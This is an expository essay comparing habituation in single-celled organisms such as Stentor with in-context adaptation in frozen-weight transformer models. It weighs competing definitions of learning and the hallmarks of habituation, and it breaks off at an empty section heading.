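# Minimal criteria for learning: simple organisms and in-context adaptation in frozen-weight models

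## Simple organisms, frozen models and the question of learning

Most research on learning concerns animals with nervous systems. But for more than a century, biologists have reported something like learning in single cells, and later in slime moulds and plants. Computer scientists now use "learning" to describe changes in a language model's behaviour that occur while its weights stay fixed. Both uses have critics, who disagree with proponents partly about the facts and partly about what counts as learning.

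*Stentor coeruleus* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism just large enough to see with the naked eye. It anchors itself to a surface to feed and contracts into a ball when jolted. If an experimenter taps its dish once a minute with the same force, the cell contracts at most of the early taps but few of the later ones. A harder tap still makes it contract. Rajan, Makushok and colleagues describe this as the cell learning to ignore the tap in *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*. *Habituation as optimal filtering* explains that this is useful because a contracted Stentor cannot feed, so it would lose feeding time if it contracted at every harmless disturbance.

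The second case involves a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave such models lists of short sentences, each followed by an arrow and an invented label. In one list, sentences about pleasant things were labeled "foo" and sentences about unpleasant things were labeled "bar". The last sentence had no label, and the model had to supply it. With one example of each label, the models answered correctly about 20% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss because a model that has seen each label only once tends to produce neither. Two examples of each raised the figure to 60–80%, and six raised it to 96%. The models failed to follow some rules however many examples the prompt contained, including rules about the third letter of a word.

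The nonsense labels matter because, if the labels were "positive" and "negative", a model could do well by drawing on what those words meant in its training text, and would hardly need the examples. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, went further and reversed the real labels, so that every positive example in the prompt was labelled "negative". One large OpenAI model's accuracy against the true labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it mostly followed the reversed rule. The GPT-3 models' accuracy fell only to about chance level. Model size matters less than it once seemed to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability first appeared at around 100 billion parameters, but Gao and Gao worked with models of three to four billion, though on simple distinctions such as animals against food.

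Researchers call all of this in-context learning. Whether it is learning is the question here, so this report uses a more neutral term, in-context adaptation, for a change in a model's outputs caused by earlier material in its input while its weights stay fixed.

### Basal cognition and the two kinds of learning

Research on Stentor belongs to basal cognition, the study of sensing, memory, learning and decision in organisms without brains or with very simple nervous systems. The essay *Reframing cognition* (2021), which opened a two-part journal issue, set out the approach under that name. Its supporters think the old habit of reserving the word "cognition" for animals with neurons is arbitrary. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of work on slime moulds, argues that organisms without brains face much the same problems as other organisms and would benefit just as much from storing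 information about their surroundings. This is a good reason to look for learning in them, but it does not show that they learn.

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, distinguish two approaches to deciding which organisms are cognitive. Philosophers have tended to start with a definition, or "mark of the cognitive", such as having inner representations, and then sort organisms by it. Every proposed mark has raised more questions than it answered. Researchers in basal cognition start instead with capacities that psychologists already study, and ask how far back in the tree of life capacities with the same function or the same ancestry appear. Their working list, which they based on behaviour already observed in bacteria, includes memory, learning, decision-making and anticipation.

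Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims also report the main objections. Some critics see no firm evidence that "learning" in a cell resembles what psychologists mean by the term. The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that fitting the same equations to a cell and an animal is weak evidence that they share a capacity, because the equations leave out how the two are related. Her objection applies at least as strongly to any comparison between a cell and a computer program.

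Nearly all experiments in this area present an organism with stimuli and measure its responses. A stimulus is an event that the organism can detect and the experimenter can repeat, such as a tap or a flash of light. A response is something measurable that the organism then does. If the organism learns, its response to a given stimulus changes because of earlier stimuli.

Pla-Mauri and Solé (2026), in *Engineering Basal Cognition*, describe non-associative learning as involving a single type of stimulus. The standard example is habituation, the decline in response seen in Stentor. In sensitization, by contrast, a strong stimulus makes the organism respond more readily in general. Neither requires a whole organism. Bonzanni, Rouleau and colleagues (2020), in *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells*, engineered human kidney cells to respond electrically to light,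 and found that the response shrank over repeated flashes and recovered once the flashes stopped.

In classical conditioning, the kind of associative learning that Pavlov studied in dogs, the response to one stimulus changes because that stimulus has been paired with another. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes a 1970s experiment in which researchers played a four-second tone to *Paramecium*, another single-celled swimmer, and gave an electric shock during the last two seconds. After two or three sessions, about half of the cells or more jerked back or turned at the tone alone. Other attempts to condition such cells with shock or heat failed. Shocks alone might make a cell react more strongly to any sound, so a positive result shows association only if the pairing of tone and shock caused the change.

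The two opening cases fall on different sides of this distinction. Stentor received one kind of stimulus repeatedly, while the language model was given sentences paired with labels, and its answer depended on how they were paired. A fair comparison therefore has to test models for both habituation and something like conditioning, without treating success at one as success at the other.

### What a transformer keeps, and what it loses

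Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that changes as it passes through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates these changes using weights, the model's numerical parameters, which may number in the billions. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts text better. Developers then usually freeze the weights and use the same ones for every user and prompt.

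Attention is the step that lets earlier tokens affect later ones. For the token at position $t$, with current representation $h_t$, the layer computes three further lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t = W_Q h_t, \qquad k_t = W_K h_t, \qquad v_t = W_V h_t .$$

It then compares the query with the keys of all tokens up to that point and takes a weighted average of their values:

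$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j ,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. (Real models add refinements, for instance to mark word order.) An earlier token whose key fits the present query well contributes a lot to the output, and one whose key fits badly contributes little. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are weights, and nothing in the prompt alters them. The keys and values depend on the prompt entirely.

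Because a token's key and value do not change when later tokens arrive, software computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. In the foo/bar task, Gao and Gao traced the rule to the cache entries for the label tokens, where each key comes to encode the class of the preceding sentence and each value the identity of the label. Exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt reverses the right answer. To test their account, they copied only the label tokens' values, from nine upper layers, from a run on the exchanged prompt into a run on the original. In one model, this reproduced 86% of the effect of exchanging the labels. The adaptation therefore has a physical location, and an experimenter can transfer it between runs without changing any weights.

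Clearing the context deletes both the text and the cache. The next prompt starts from the same weights with no trace of the previous one, so the model that had just reached 96% on foo and bar returns to its starting accuracy. A program built around the model can save notes and insert them into a later prompt, but the model then processes them as new input.

If someone deletes the model's cache but keeps the text, the software can rebuild the cache by processing the earlier examples again, and only time is lost. Stentor has no such record of a tap, so the tap can affect the next response only through a change in the cell. One could therefore describe the model as responding to one long present stimulus rather than to a history. One could also describe it as responding to a history, because the tokens arrive in order and each adds to the cache, which affects how the model processes the next.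 Either description is possible, but the second is more useful for comparing models with organisms.

### State and parameter

An everyday thermostat shows the distinction on which much of the later argument turns. The current temperature of the room is a state: it changes as the system runs. The set point on the dial is a parameter: it stays put and governs what the system does at each temperature. Someone opens a window. Whether the heating comes on depends on how warm the room already was, so the same event can have different results with the dial untouched. In symbols, with state $x$, input $u$, output $y$ and parameters $\theta$,

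$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t; \theta), \qquad y_t = g(x_t, u_t; \theta).$$

For a transformer in use, $u_t$ is the incoming token, $x_t$ the cache so far, $\theta$ the frozen weights and $y_t$ the next-token probabilities. In-context adaptation is a change in $x$ with $\theta$ held constant.

In the mathematical account of Stentor that Rajan and colleagues use, a cell is either responsive or unresponsive. For taps of a given strength and timing, four fixed numbers describe it: the probability of contracting in each state and the probability of switching in each direction. Habituation happens when cells switch from responsive to unresponsive, while the four numbers stay the same. Described this way, Stentor habituates by changing state under constant parameters, as a frozen-weight model does when it adapts in context. The change in the cell is therefore not enough to show that the cell learns and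 the model does not. Rajan and colleagues' only requirement for learning is that past history changes the system's internal state.

That is a fact about one model of the cell. A biophysicist who modelled the cell's touch-sensitive channels might write the same change as a shift in a channel parameter. The boundary between state and parameter depends on what the modeller chooses to hold fixed, and over how long. If the thermostat has a timer that lowers the set point at night, the set point becomes part of the state. In language models the boundary looks more natural than it is because engineers keep the weights in a separate file, but it can blur there too. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a transformer block with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context after a small change to some of its weights.

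The thermostat's state changes with past events, but hardly anyone would say that it learns. Counting every such change as learning would make the term far too broad, so a criterion for learning must include something more that distinguishes Stentor from a thermostat.

### Why compare models with cells

Single-celled organisms are useful for defining minimal criteria for learning because they have no language and no synapses, the junctions between neurons. Researchers can ask people what they remember and look for changed synapses in rats, but anyone who claims that a single cell learns has to say which stimuli, on which schedule, should produce which change in response, and which more ordinary explanations the experiment has excluded.

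Researchers learned this from cases where the work had been left half done, including some in animals with simple nervous systems. In 1905 Wagner found that *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, stopped contracting when he prodded it often. As *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* recounts, he never ran the test that would have told habituation from tiredness. Some fifty years later Rushforth and colleagues repeated the finding, then switched to a light stimulus, and the animal contracted again. It had been able to contract all along. (The review calls this dishabituation. On the stricter usage, which requires the response to the *original* stimulus to return, it shows stimulus specificity. Small differences of this sort decide whether an organism passes a test.)

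Criteria of this kind mention inputs, outputs and timing but mostly don't specify what the system is made of, so they can be applied to language models. Other ideas from the field that produced them are harder to apply. *Counting with Cilia* quotes a definition on which basal cognition serves "the furtherance of existential goals", but a language model does not feed, flee or reproduce. It also shares no ancestors with any organism. Stentor is of interest partly because neurons may have inherited their methods from cells like it. UCSF, the university where the Stentor group works, reports evidence that the cell habituates with the help of an enzyme that animal neurons also use to adjust their sensitivity. A transformer could not have an evolutionary link of this kind. If the comparison between organisms and models holds, it holds only at the level of function, which is where Figdor's objection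 applies.

The question is whether in-context adaptation counts as learning under the same criteria that biologists use for cells and plants. Writers on language models have not agreed on an answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states that learning can occur while a model is in use, but adds that the process can also be viewed as activating knowledge from training. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) argues that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning, but finds in large-scale tests that it generalises poorly to unseen tasks. That finding concerns how well models learn rather than whether they learn, and biologists do not require Stentor to generalise to unseen tasks to count as a learner.

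If the same criteria are to apply to cells and models without change, a critic who requires a model's weights to change must require an equivalent change in a cell. An enthusiast who counts any effect of context as learning must accept an equally loose standard for the cell, and probably for a thermostat. Some tests still have to be adapted. To see whether a habituated Stentor recovers, the experimenter stops tapping and waits. Waiting has no effect on a language model, because its cache stays the same until more text arrives. Withholding the stimulus must therefore mean either feeding the model unrelated text or clearing the context, and clearing the context restores the original response only by erasing everything the model had taken in.

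## What counts as learning: the main definitions

Biologists and computer scientists have no agreed definition of learning that applies to both a cell and a language model. *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (Barron, Hebets and colleagues, 2015) collects more than fifty definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and machine learning. Several textbooks define particular kinds of learning, such as habituation, but not learning in general.

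The obvious definition of learning, a change in behaviour caused by experience, is too broad. Someone who sprains an ankle walks more slowly afterwards, but nobody would call that learning. The psychologist Michael Domjan, from whom Barron and colleagues take this example, points out that fatigue, maturation and changes in motivation also alter behaviour. Most definitions therefore add a condition to exclude such cases, and that condition may also determine whether Stentor and a language model count as learners.

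Five cases help compare the definitions. A muscle grows stronger when its owner lifts weights. (The lifter also becomes more skilled, which is learning on almost any view, but the case here is only the muscle's growth.) Skin darkens in sunlight and then burns less easily. A Stentor stops contracting at a repeated tap. A seedling on a windowsill bends towards the light. A frozen-weight model reads a dozen sentences labelled "foo" or "bar" and labels the next one correctly. Hardly anyone would say that the muscle, the skin or the seedling learns, so a definition that includes them is probably too broad.

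### Learning as changed behaviour

Functional definitions treat learning as an effect of the environment on behaviour and leave open what happens inside the organism. In 2013 the psychologists Jan De Houwer, Dermot Barnes-Holmes and Agnes Moors defined it as "changes in the behavior of an organism" that are "the result of regularities in ..." (quoted by Barron and colleagues). A regularity involves more than a single event at a single moment. Examples are a repeated tap, a tone that comes with a shock, and a lever press that brings food. A person who jumps at a single loud bang hasn't learned anything by jumping, because the bang changed their behaviour without being part of a regularity.

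*Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* (De Houwer and Hughes, 2023) extended the definition beyond organisms, to "changes in the way a system behaves toward a stimulus" that are caused by regularities in the system's environment. As *Machine Psychology* explains, De Houwer and Hughes also replaced "response" with "state transition", a term that applies equally to a machine and to a rat that switches from exploring its cage to pressing a lever. De Houwer's reason, given in an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, was that different systems probably store information by different mechanisms, so defining learning as storage makes them hard to compare. The broader definition is useful for comparing a pond organism with a transformer, because an experimenter can vary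 the regularity, hold everything else constant and observe what each system does.

The main objection is that learning can occur without a change in behaviour. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, call this the problem of "behavioral silence". In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik let rats wander through a maze that contained no food. The rats showed little sign of knowing the maze until food appeared, and then soon ran it as well as rats that had found food there from the start. A functional definition can handle this case, because the earlier wandering did eventually change what the rats did. But an observer using that definition cannot say that the rats have learned until food exposes the change, and most people would say that they had learned the maze before then. Lövdén and colleagues conclude that De Houwer and Hughes have defined learned behaviour, which is the product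 of learning. De Houwer accepts the description, having used the same phrase in the interview for what he was defining.

### Learning as an internal change

Mechanistic definitions place learning inside the organism. Domjan's, which Barron and colleagues also quote, is "an enduring change in the mechanisms of behavior" that involves particular stimuli or responses and results from earlier experience with them or similar ones. Tolman's rats count as having learned under this definition, because their mechanisms could change before their behaviour did. But to apply it, a researcher has to find and measure the mechanism, and also decide which mechanisms count. Muscles and joints are mechanisms of behaviour in the ordinary sense. Excluding them means restricting the phrase to the mechanisms that support learning, which requires some prior idea of what learning is.

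Some definitions name the mechanism. The psychologist Mariam Aly describes learning as "a change in how the nervous system works as a function of experience" in The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn*. This is a sensible working definition for research on human memory, but it can't help decide whether Stentor learns, because it rules out learning in any organism without neurons, whatever an experiment finds.

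In 1997 the psychologist Sheldon Lachman objected to identifying learning with its results. He defined learning as the process by which "a relatively stable modification in stimulus-response relations" comes about through "functional environmental interaction via the senses". The distinction matters because the same product can have different origins. One Stentor might ignore a tap because it has received thirty of them, and another because a drug has blocked its touch-sensitive channels. When Gao and Gao copied cached values from one run of a language model into another, the second run behaved largely as if its prompt had contained the exchanged labels. The model had processed no such prompt in that run, so it had the product of learning without the process. De Houwer and Hughes would also exclude this case, since they distinguish learning from programming a system.

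### Learning as gaining information

Cognitive psychologists and neuroscientists often define learning by what the learner acquires. The definitions that Barron and colleagues list include Jerry Rudy's, "the process of acquiring new information". LibreTexts' *Learning Genes and Adaptation* adds that the animal must acquire the information during its own lifetime, which excludes what a species has inherited through evolution.

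How much this excludes depends on what "information" means. In information theory, an internal state $M$ carries information about past stimuli $U$ if knowing $M$ reduces one's uncertainty about $U$:

$$I(U;M) = H(U) - H(U \mid M) > 0 ,$$

where $H(U)$ measures the uncertainty about the stimuli before anyone looks at $M$, and $H(U \mid M)$ the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Almost any lasting effect of the environment meets this condition. A suntan is evidence of last week's weather, a thick biceps is evidence of weightlifting, and the curve of a seedling's stem indicates where the window is.

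The cognitive scientist Randy Gallistel has a more demanding definition. On the representational theory he favours, "the brain computes a representation of the experienced world", which then guides behaviour. He contrasts this with associative theories, on which experience rewires the brain so that the animal behaves better, without the brain computing any such representation. A standard example of his is the desert ant, which keeps a running record of its distance and direction from the nest as it searches for food and can then walk straight home along a route it has never taken. The record represents a fact about the world, and the ant uses it to work out what to do. A suntan would not count as learning on this view, because nothing uses it to work out what to do.

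### Encoding, retention and recall

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study how learning and consciousness evolved, define learning as a sequence in which a stimulus changes the organism's internal state (encoding), some trace of the change outlasts the stimulus (retention), and the trace later alters how the organism responds (recall). This definition does not require neurons and covers very simple learners. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) propose a distinctive, richer type of learning as the marker of the transition from non-conscious to conscious life. Ginsburg and Jablonka can therefore call a habituating cell a learner without suggesting that it is conscious.

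Other writers with evolution in mind require that learning benefit the organism. Robert Rescorla defined it as a process by which an organism benefits from experience because its later behaviour is better suited to its surroundings. Taken literally, this excludes coming to fear all dogs after one bite, or memorising a wrong telephone number. A more defensible version is that the ability to learn evolved because it usually helps, though particular instances may do harm.

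### Low error on new cases

Learning theory, the mathematical study of machine learning, concerns how well a learner performs on cases it has not seen. Suppose that cases $x$ with correct answers $y$ occur with some fixed probabilities $D$. A learner receives a sample $S$ of $n$ examples and produces a rule $h_S$. The error of a rule is the probability that it gets a fresh case wrong, and the learner succeeds if, for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, some number of examples is enough to ensure that

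$$\Pr_S\big[\operatorname{err}(h_S) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta, \qquad \operatorname{err}(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[h(x) \ne y\big].$$

In words, the learner will probably find an approximately correct rule. Leslie Valiant's influential 1984 version requires the learner to do this within limits on computing time, for every rule in a stated class and however likely each case is.

The formula contains nothing about duration or about the learner's insides. A frozen model therefore fits its form: $S$ is the list of examples in the prompt, and $h_S$ is the model's way of answering once it has read them. The models that Gao and Gao tested reached a low error on the foo/bar rule but never picked up rules about a word's third letter. On this view the same model learns some rules and not others. (A finite test can't show that more examples would push the error as low as one likes, which is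 what the formula strictly demands.)

Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook definition is looser. A computer program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, on some chosen measure, "improves with experience". Loeckx (2017), in *The Case for Meta-Cognitive Machine Learning*, calls the usual definitions of machine learning behaviourist because they rely on external measures of performance. Loeckx also argues that finding more probable, efficient and abstract representations is just as central. The disagreement between De Houwer and Gallistel therefore has a counterpart in computer science. Mitchell was writing about programs, and his definition can become too broad when applied to other systems. If "computer program" is replaced with "system", a muscle learns, because its performance at lifting, measured by the weight lifted, improves with training.

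### One definition or several

Barron and colleagues think it is a mistake to search for a single best definition of learning. An ecologist who models how song spreads through a bird population needs only a definition based on change in behaviour, while a neuroscientist may need one that includes the mechanism. Barron and colleagues compare "learning" with "gene" and "fitness", terms that remain useful although no single definition suits every purpose. To cover the different definitions, they offer an umbrella concept, which defines learning as "a structured updating of system properties based on the processing of new information". They state that machines and reflex arcs can learn in this sense.

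Lövdén and colleagues agree that an umbrella definition is needed but find this one too loose, because information processing of some sort also occurs when hormones act or a body matures. By their definition, a system learns when it takes in and processes outside information and its properties change as a result, altering both what it could do (its "behavioral potential") and how it reacts to the same information. Someone who learned from reading that Paris is the capital of France will react differently on reading it again. The definition includes behavioral potential to cover learning that doesn't show in behavior, like that of Tolman's rats.

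Using several definitions of learning is fine as long as people say which one they mean. But when comparing two systems, someone can apply a functional definition to language models and a mechanistic one to cells, or the reverse, and get whichever answer they prefer. A broad definition can also group very different processes together. Technion's *Learning systems outside neuroscience*, a summary of work by Shomar and colleagues, suggests that little is gained by treating bacteria that follow a chemical gradient as doing the same thing as a student learning to solve an integral. It also argues that a shared term can help researchers notice general principles, such as exploration, that recur in very different systems. The term can be useful in this way even if the systems don't all learn in exactly the same sense.

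### The five cases

The table shows what counts as learning under each definition as worded. "Disputed" means the answer depends on how one reads a term in the definition.

| Definition | Muscle | Suntan | Habituating cell | Bending plant | Model given examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changed by regularities | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Enduring change in mechanisms of behaviour | Disputed | No | Disputed | No | Disputed |
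| Stable change produced via the senses | No | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Any information about past events | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A representation of the world | No | No | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| Encoding, retention and recall | No | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Low error on new cases | No | No | No | No | Yes, for some rules |
| Structured updating from new information | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
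| Updating that alters reactions to the same information | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes |

Read literally, the functional definition counts muscle growth from weightlifting as learning, because repeated lifting is a regularity and after weeks of it a person responds differently to the same barbell. A defender can reply that muscle size is a fact about the body, not a response, but raising the bar is a response. A suntan is easier to exclude if only whole organisms behave, but harder under the 2023 version of the definition, which already covers genes, because skin is also a system and reddens less in the same sun after repeated exposure. Domjan's definition leaves the muscle example in doubt because it is unclear whether a muscle is a mechanism of behaviour in his sense.

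Under both umbrella definitions, whether tanning and muscle growth count as learning depends on whether sunlight or a heavy load is "information". Skin cells detect damage from ultraviolet light and respond by making pigment, which looks like some kind of processing. Lövdén and colleagues concede that the word "information" "opens a can of worms". Lachman's phrase "via the senses" excludes both cases, since the load acts on the muscle and the light on the skin without a sense organ needing to detect them.

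Most of the definitions count a habituating cell as learning, provided that its response isn't declining because of fatigue or sensory adaptation. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier (2016), in *Learning in Plants*, require researchers to rule out both before calling any such decline learning. Under Domjan's definition, the answer depends on how long a change must last to be "enduring". It is more doubtful that the cell represents anything. The two-state account of Stentor explains the declining response without assuming that the cell's unresponsive state stands for "this tap is harmless", and there is no evidence that the cell uses that state for anything except not contracting. Learning theory excludes the cell because nobody gives it examples with right and wrong answers.

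Terminology makes some of these disagreements look larger than they are. *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* criticizes scientists for calling a process "learning" in animals and "adaptation" in slime moulds and amoebae even when measurements do not distinguish the two. The criticism is fair where the measurements match, which experimenters have to establish case by case.

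The textbook chapter *Defining Learning* says a sunflower's turning towards the sun is not learning because it is a growth response. The conclusion seems right, but a plant could in principle learn something and express it by growing. A better reason is that the light acting on the plant explains the bend, without any change in how the plant responds to light. The case would be different if earlier light from the left changed how a seedling responded to light from the right.

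Barron and colleagues' umbrella definition does not clearly exclude even a seedling's ordinary bending toward light, because the seedling processes new information about the light's direction and updates its shape. The added clause about reactions to the same information does exclude it. This difference affects the wider debate because *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* uses the looser definition to argue that plants learn.

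Under the functional definition, a frozen-weight model given labelled sentences in its prompt learns if the prompt counts as its environment, because the pairing of sentences with labels is a regularity that changes the model's answers. Under Lachman's definition, it is unclear whether incoming tokens count as input "via the senses" and whether a change that disappears with the context is "relatively stable". The same doubt about stability applies to Domjan's definition and to Ginsburg and Jablonka's, although within a single context the model's cache encodes and retains the examples, and attention uses them later.

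The model more plausibly has a representation in Gallistel's sense than the cell does. The copied cache values carried the identity of the labels, and changing those values changed the answers, so later steps of the computation must use them. But they represent a convention in the prompt, which may not count as "the experienced world". De Wynter also denies that in-context learning explicitly encodes a given observation.

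### What the disagreements turn on

Some of these verdicts depend on how long the change must last, and the definitions contradict one another on this. Among the definitions collected by Barron and colleagues, Gregory Kimble's requires a "more or less permanent" change, and Pat Langley and Herbert Simon's requires one that improves performance "more or less irreversibly". But Daniel Papaj and Ronald Prokopy, who studied learning in plant-eating insects, proposed among their criteria that the change should wane once the experience stops, or after a novel experience or an injury. Habituation meets this criterion but fails the other two requirements, because the response is supposed to come back.

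Lövdén and colleagues think that even most defenders of functional definitions would agree that a change in behaviour always has some internal counterpart. The dispute is over which changes count as learning and whether they must be inside the system. The slime mould *Physarum* leaves a trail of slime as it moves and generally avoids ground it has already covered. *Thoughts from the forest floor* calls this trail an externalised spatial memory. When researchers coat the whole surface with slime beforehand, the organism can no longer distinguish where it has been. A strict mechanistic definition would exclude this case because the record is outside the organism, on the dish. It would also exclude a model that depends on notes in a file, but not one that depends on its cache.

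If learning has to benefit the learner, Stentor meets the criterion and the language model does not. Stentor gains feeding time by ignoring a harmless tap, whereas a language model gains nothing from answering "foo". Mitchell uses a score instead of a benefit, but then someone has to choose the score. When Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in a prompt, the large model followed them. It did badly against the true labels but got most answers right by the rule in the prompt. Whether its performance improved depends on which set of labels the experimenter treats as correct.

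Finally, the definitions disagree about what the change must depend on. Learning theory requires a relation between a case and its answer, so it excludes habituation, which needs only one repeated stimulus. De Houwer's regularities include both relations and repetition, so his definition can count Stentor and the language model as learners. But repetition alone is a weak requirement, since a muscle also changes with repeated use. The cell differs from the muscle in how selective the change is. A stronger muscle is stronger for any load, while a Stentor that has stopped contracting at taps of one strength still contracts at a harder tap.

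## Habituation and its ten hallmarks

Stentor's selectivity illustrates stimulus specificity, one of ten properties biologists look for when testing for habituation. The list took a long time to settle. *Habituation to pain*, a review of how people respond to repeated painful stimuli, dates the first research description of habituation to 1887 and notes that researchers in various fields later called it "adaptation", "extinction" or "fatigue". Adaptation and fatigue are now the names of other processes that can weaken a response, and experimenters have to rule them out.

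In 1966 Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer listed nine properties that recurred in studies of vertebrates and suggested including them in the definition of habituation. Eckert, Vidal-Saez and colleagues (2024) recount in *Biochemically plausible models of habituation for single-cell learning* that Eric Kandel later found the same properties in the sea snail *Aplysia*. In 2009 Rankin and colleagues, who between them had studied both vertebrates and invertebrates, added long-term habituation as a tenth property. They also extended the item on frequency, because experiments had shown that a response recovers sooner after more frequent stimulation.

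| No. | Hallmark | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Habituation | The response to a repeated stimulus shrinks until it levels off. |
| 2 | Spontaneous recovery | The response returns, at least partly, after a period without the stimulus. |
| 3 | Potentiation of habituation | After several rounds of stimulation and recovery, the response shrinks faster or further. |
| 4 | Frequency sensitivity | When the stimulus comes more often, the response shrinks faster or further, and afterwards it recovers sooner. |
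| 5 | Intensity sensitivity | The response to a weak stimulus shrinks faster or further than the response to a strong one, which may not shrink at all. |
| 6 | Subliminal accumulation | More repetitions still have an effect after the response has levelled off, for instance by delaying recovery. |
| 7 | Stimulus specificity | The decline does not extend fully to other stimuli. |
| 8 | Dishabituation | After a different, usually strong, stimulus, the response to the original one returns. |
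| 9 | Habituation of dishabituation | The different stimulus restores the response less each time it occurs. |
| 10 | Long-term habituation | Some schedules of stimulation have effects that last for hours, days or weeks. |

Abramson and Chicas-Mosier list only eight hallmarks, omitting long-term habituation and subliminal accumulation. They also list generalization in place of the 2009 list's specificity, meaning that habituation to one stimulus carries over to similar ones. The two are compatible, since a decline in response can extend to similar stimuli but not to very different ones.

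The hallmarks also apply well beyond startle and withdrawal. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* treats a reward as the repeated stimulus and derives predictions from the hallmarks. For example, hallmark 4 predicts that an animal that can earn a reward every 10 seconds will slow down more within a session than one that can earn it every 100 seconds.

### Which hallmarks are necessary

In *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026) hold that a system needs only the first two hallmarks to count as habituating. In their view, the other eight describe extra structure that only some habituating systems have. The list summarises decades of work on particular animals, and they prefer to treat it with caution rather than as a checklist.

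Their formal criteria apply to a stimulus that arrives in regular pulses. Let $y[k]$ be the highest response during period $k$, counting from zero. The system habituates if some regular stimulus produces responses that never rise from one pulse to the next and that really do fall at the start:

$$0 \le y[k+1] \le y[k] \ \text{ for all } k \ge 0, \qquad y[k+1] < y[k] \ \text{ for } k = 0,\dots,K, \ \text{ with some } K>0 .$$

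It recovers if, after pulse $k$, the experimenter can leave out some number $m$ of pulses and get a larger response to the next one:

$$y[k+m+1] > y[k] .$$

These criteria are lenient in that a single suitable stimulus is enough and any degree of recovery counts, but they are too strict for real data. A Stentor either contracts or doesn't, so a single contraction after a run of non-contractions would break the rule that responses never rise. The criteria make sense for a cell only if $y$ is its probability of contracting, which an experimenter has to estimate from many cells or many taps. Smart and colleagues list this as an open problem.

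Eckert and colleagues take the stricter view that a declining response alone is not adequate evidence of habituation. They reached this conclusion after finding it easy to make model networks whose responses decline and recover, but hard to make ones with frequency sensitivity. They consider frequency and intensity sensitivity the critical hallmarks.

The light-sensitive kidney cells of Bonzanni and colleagues show why this choice matters. They meet both formal criteria, but their response declined less and more slowly with weak flashes than with strong ones, which is the reverse of intensity sensitivity. The time constant of the decline, the number of flashes over which most of it takes place, was 10.5 for the weakest light and 3.4 for the strongest. Full recovery took 26.7 seconds at every flash rate, so frequent stimulation didn't hasten it. More frequent flashes produced a deeper decline,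 but it took more flashes. The cells therefore pass the first half of hallmark 4 only because the official wording requires a "more rapid and/or more pronounced" decline.

The lenient view is easier to defend as a definition. Even animals don't reliably show every hallmark. Samuel Gershman's *Habituation as optimal filtering* mentions two studies whose results conflict with subliminal accumulation, and it would be odd to conclude that the animals in them did not habituate. Similarly, if a search through model networks fails to find a property, that shows only that the property is rare among those networks. Eckert and colleagues are right, though, that decline and recovery are weak evidence on their own. A tired muscle also responds less and less, then recovers with rest, so researchers use specificity and dishabituation as controls for fatigue.

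### Why a linear system cannot habituate

A system is linear if its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each alone. It is time-invariant if delaying an input delays the response by the same amount and doesn't otherwise change it. Smart and colleagues show that no linear time-invariant system can habituate if its output never falls below zero. The outputs of interest here, such as the concentration of a substance or the probability of a contraction, are never negative.

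A single pulse is enough to see why. Give one to a system at rest and call the response $p(t)$. It may rise and fall in any pattern, but it is never negative. Now give a second pulse, one period $T$ after the first. By time-invariance, the second pulse alone would produce the same curve, $T$ later. By linearity, the actual response is the sum of the two curves. In the second period, then, the system repeats everything it did in the first and adds whatever remains of its response to the first pulse. Since that remainder can't be negative, the total can't be smaller than before. Each later pulse adds another remainder. At a moment $s$ within period $k$,

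$$y(kT+s) \;=\; \sum_{j=0}^{k} p(s+jT) \;=\; y\big((k-1)T+s\big) + p(s+kT) \;\ge\; y\big((k-1)T+s\big) .$$

The peaks can stay level or grow, but they can't fall. Smart and colleagues state the argument for trains of pulses instead of single pulses, but it depends on the same two properties.

The condition that the output stays above zero is essential. One of their examples is a weight on a heavily damped spring, where the output is the weight's velocity. A push sends the weight outwards and the spring then draws it slowly back, so its velocity is negative when the next push arrives. The rest of the old response subtracts from the new one, so the peaks shrink even though the system is linear. Stentor has no equivalent, because a cell can't contract by a negative amount.

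The result excludes very little as a test of what habituates, because almost nothing alive is linear. No cell can keep doubling its response each time the stimulus doubles. The result is more useful to someone building a model, who now knows that at least one step must be nonlinear.

### The minimal model

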